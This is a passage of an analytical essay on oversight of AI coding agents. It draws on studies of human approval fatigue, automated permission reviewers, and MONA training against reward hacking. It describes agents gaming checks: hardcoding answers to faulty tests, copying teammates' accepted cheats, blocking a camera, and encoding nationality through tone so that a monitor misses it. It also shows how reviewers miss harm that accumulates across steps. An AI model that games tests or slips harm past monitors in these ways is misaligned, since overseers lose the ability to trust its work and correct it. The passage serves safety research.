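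This difference fits the idea that people resist a whole more readily than its parts, but it may also have simpler explanations. People can reject a plan to ask for changes, and once they have approved one, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable.

Many users stop reviewing individual steps as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News's summary of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes trust building steadily, but notes that some users may just be changing a default setting that never suited them.

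Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Many of them seem to have stopped approving steps in advance and started watching the work and stepping in. This looks more like a change of method than like the wearing down of the parent in Schelling's story, who gave way a little more each time.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code does not replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

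Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The habits were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

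Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also want software to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused one command can reasonably try another way to get the same result, and the reviewer has to recognise and refuse each attempt separately.

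### Tests of human reviewers

Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers get worse as they tire. Anthropic has since tested something close to this on people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

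If the employee in the dashboard example had a 13.6 percent chance of catching each request, all five would get through about 48 percent of the time. The employee's actual chance may be lower, because the testers' command was openly dangerous and the requests in the dashboard example were not. On the other hand, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner, which could account for some of the decline. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing a replacement for manual approval.

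Permission requests don't always show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, approving a request to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

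People did much better when they saw plain descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven that went beyond the tasks.

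They were much more lenient with extras that seemed helpful. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 11 let it buy the lounge pass. This supports the point that approvers, unlike governments losing territory, often have a good reason to say yes. It also complicates Yan's measure, because some people may have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked.

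Another 35 participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the tasks. This group blocked about 40 percent of such actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules.

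A "never" rule is a commitment with a clear threshold, in Schelling's sense, but most participants preferred to keep their options open, much as Eisenhower and Dulles did over Quemoy. They then judged each request on its own merits, with the details of a plausible case in front of them. It is less clear why they approved more than people who had made no rules. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The assignment was also not fully random, because late recruits all went into the group that wrote rules.

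### Automated reviewers

An automated check that Anthropic tested on the same dangerous commands blocked 89 percent of them, and its performance did not decline during a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

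These results weaken the comparison with states in one respect. Much of a defender's difficulty comes from having to decide repeatedly under pressure, and an automated reviewer removes some of that difficulty because it doesn't tire. But it can still miss a pattern if it judges each action separately.

In another part of Yan's study, a model judged each action separately and sent doubtful ones to a person for approval. It sent on all seven actions that went beyond the tasks, along with three necessary ones. The 44 people who received these referrals approved the seven overreaching actions 46 percent of the time. Judging the actions separately did no harm here, because each one could be recognised as overreach without looking at the others.

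Anthropic's own reviewer sees much more of the record. It reads everything the user has written and every command the agent has issued, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic showed it those as well, it was worse at catching cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

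A longer record is therefore not necessarily better. A reviewer seems to need to know what the person authorised and what the agent has already done, but the agent's justifications can mislead it. Anthropic acknowledges that without the results of those actions, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell where a file name or a target came from. Hossain and colleagues' system caught far more cumulative violations when it kept that kind of history. Their study is a more direct test of whether a reviewer can recognise harm that accumulates across steps, but not of whether a longer transcript helps.

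In March Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The reviewer missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". Schelling's point about precedent applies here too, because the reviewer treated permission for one step as permission for the next.

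### One accepted cheat

Precedents also affect the agents that propose the steps. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem normally included one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

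Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

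| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first acceptance had most of the effect, whereas in Schelling's account a commitment weakens over many incidents. In many cases, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated without any precedent. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with four out of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without that sentence. The rule against cheating was the same, but the agents working alone knew that the check would not enforce it. Schelling's challengers likewise look for actions that a defender forbids but will not respond to.

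Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. One likely reason is that every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed other agents code that would pass it. A company that refuses an agent's request may likewise leave a record of the attempt where the next agent can read it.

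Warnings also seem to work better before a cheat has been accepted. After a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated when the file didn't label the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the file marked it as accepted. This resembles the advantage of objecting before a challenger has completed its step.

In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. This is mildly reassuring about an open agency that passes notes from one planning cycle to the next, although notes about permissions may affect agents differently from notes about a programming problem.

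Vaid's experiments support the comparison with states on precedent but provide little evidence about escalation, because the cheats spread without growing. Schelling's precedents weaken the defender's position, whereas the precedents in these experiments changed what the other agents did. The effect was also not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

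### Training an agent not to set up later gains

Maass's challenger takes a slice partly because it expects to take more. A government can try to discourage that expectation but cannot retrain its rival, whereas developers can retrain an AI agent. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to prepare for later gains.

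In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. It sometimes learns to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, at least two of which must be combined for the hack to work. The five dashboard requests had the same structure.

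Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is a discount factor. MONA favours the action that maximises only

r₀ + A

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge this in advance, without seeing what the action leads to.

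Suppose the agent copies the customer orders in week 1, which earns nothing immediately but makes possible a leak that earns 10 points in week 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week (all these numbers are invented), ordinary training would credit the copy with about 6.6 points. Under MONA, the copy earns only what the overseer thinks a test copy is worth. If the overseer sees no use for an extra permission, the agent earns nothing by requesting it, even if the leak would require it.

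Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence approval of its current step, for instance by making a request sound more useful than it is.

Researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower during training, but its code did better on independent tests.

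In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. The model given ordinary training learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

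In the third setting, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data for one version of this experiment and found that the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

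These experiments support a part of the comparison that the approval data cannot test. Training alone can produce a series of steps that each look acceptable but together do something the overseer would have refused, even if nobody planned it. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the settings to bring out this behavior, and two of the three involved only two steps.

The method stops working if the overseer judges a step by its results. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the result when a second, unchanging model completed the decision, and the hints about nationality came back. An employer who praises any request that turns out well would create a similar incentive.

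MONA also lowers performance, because an agent cannot learn a good strategy whose value its overseer doesn't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025. MONA does not prevent a single harmful action, and it does not guarantee protection against an agent that has acquired a long-term aim in some other way. It also would not necessarily stop five honest requests from adding up to a leak.

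Later work leaves it uncertain how much MONA reduces performance. In *MONA three month later*, the same researchers report that MONA could make an agent in the grid setting unlearn cheating it already knew. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in that setting with simple programs that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. Heath trained these agents very briefly and mostly ran each version once. The absence of cheating may also mean little, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything has few chances to cheat.

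### Hidden goals in real use

None of these studies found a deployed agent pursuing a hidden goal through a series of separately approved steps. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing agents pursue goals of their own in practice, although it tests each new model for this. The incidents it described came from agents that were too eager to help, such as one that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

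None of the studies of people tested whether they notice when individually harmless requests add up to harm. Anthropic's testers saw one openly dangerous command, and Yan's participants saw seven unrelated actions that went too far. The jar-of-pennies experiments examined a similar question about gradual change, but Bazerman no longer stands by their claims.

A successful series would also be hard to find. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they would not include a series that nobody questioned. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Many of the others would struggle to reconstruct what they had approved over five weeks.
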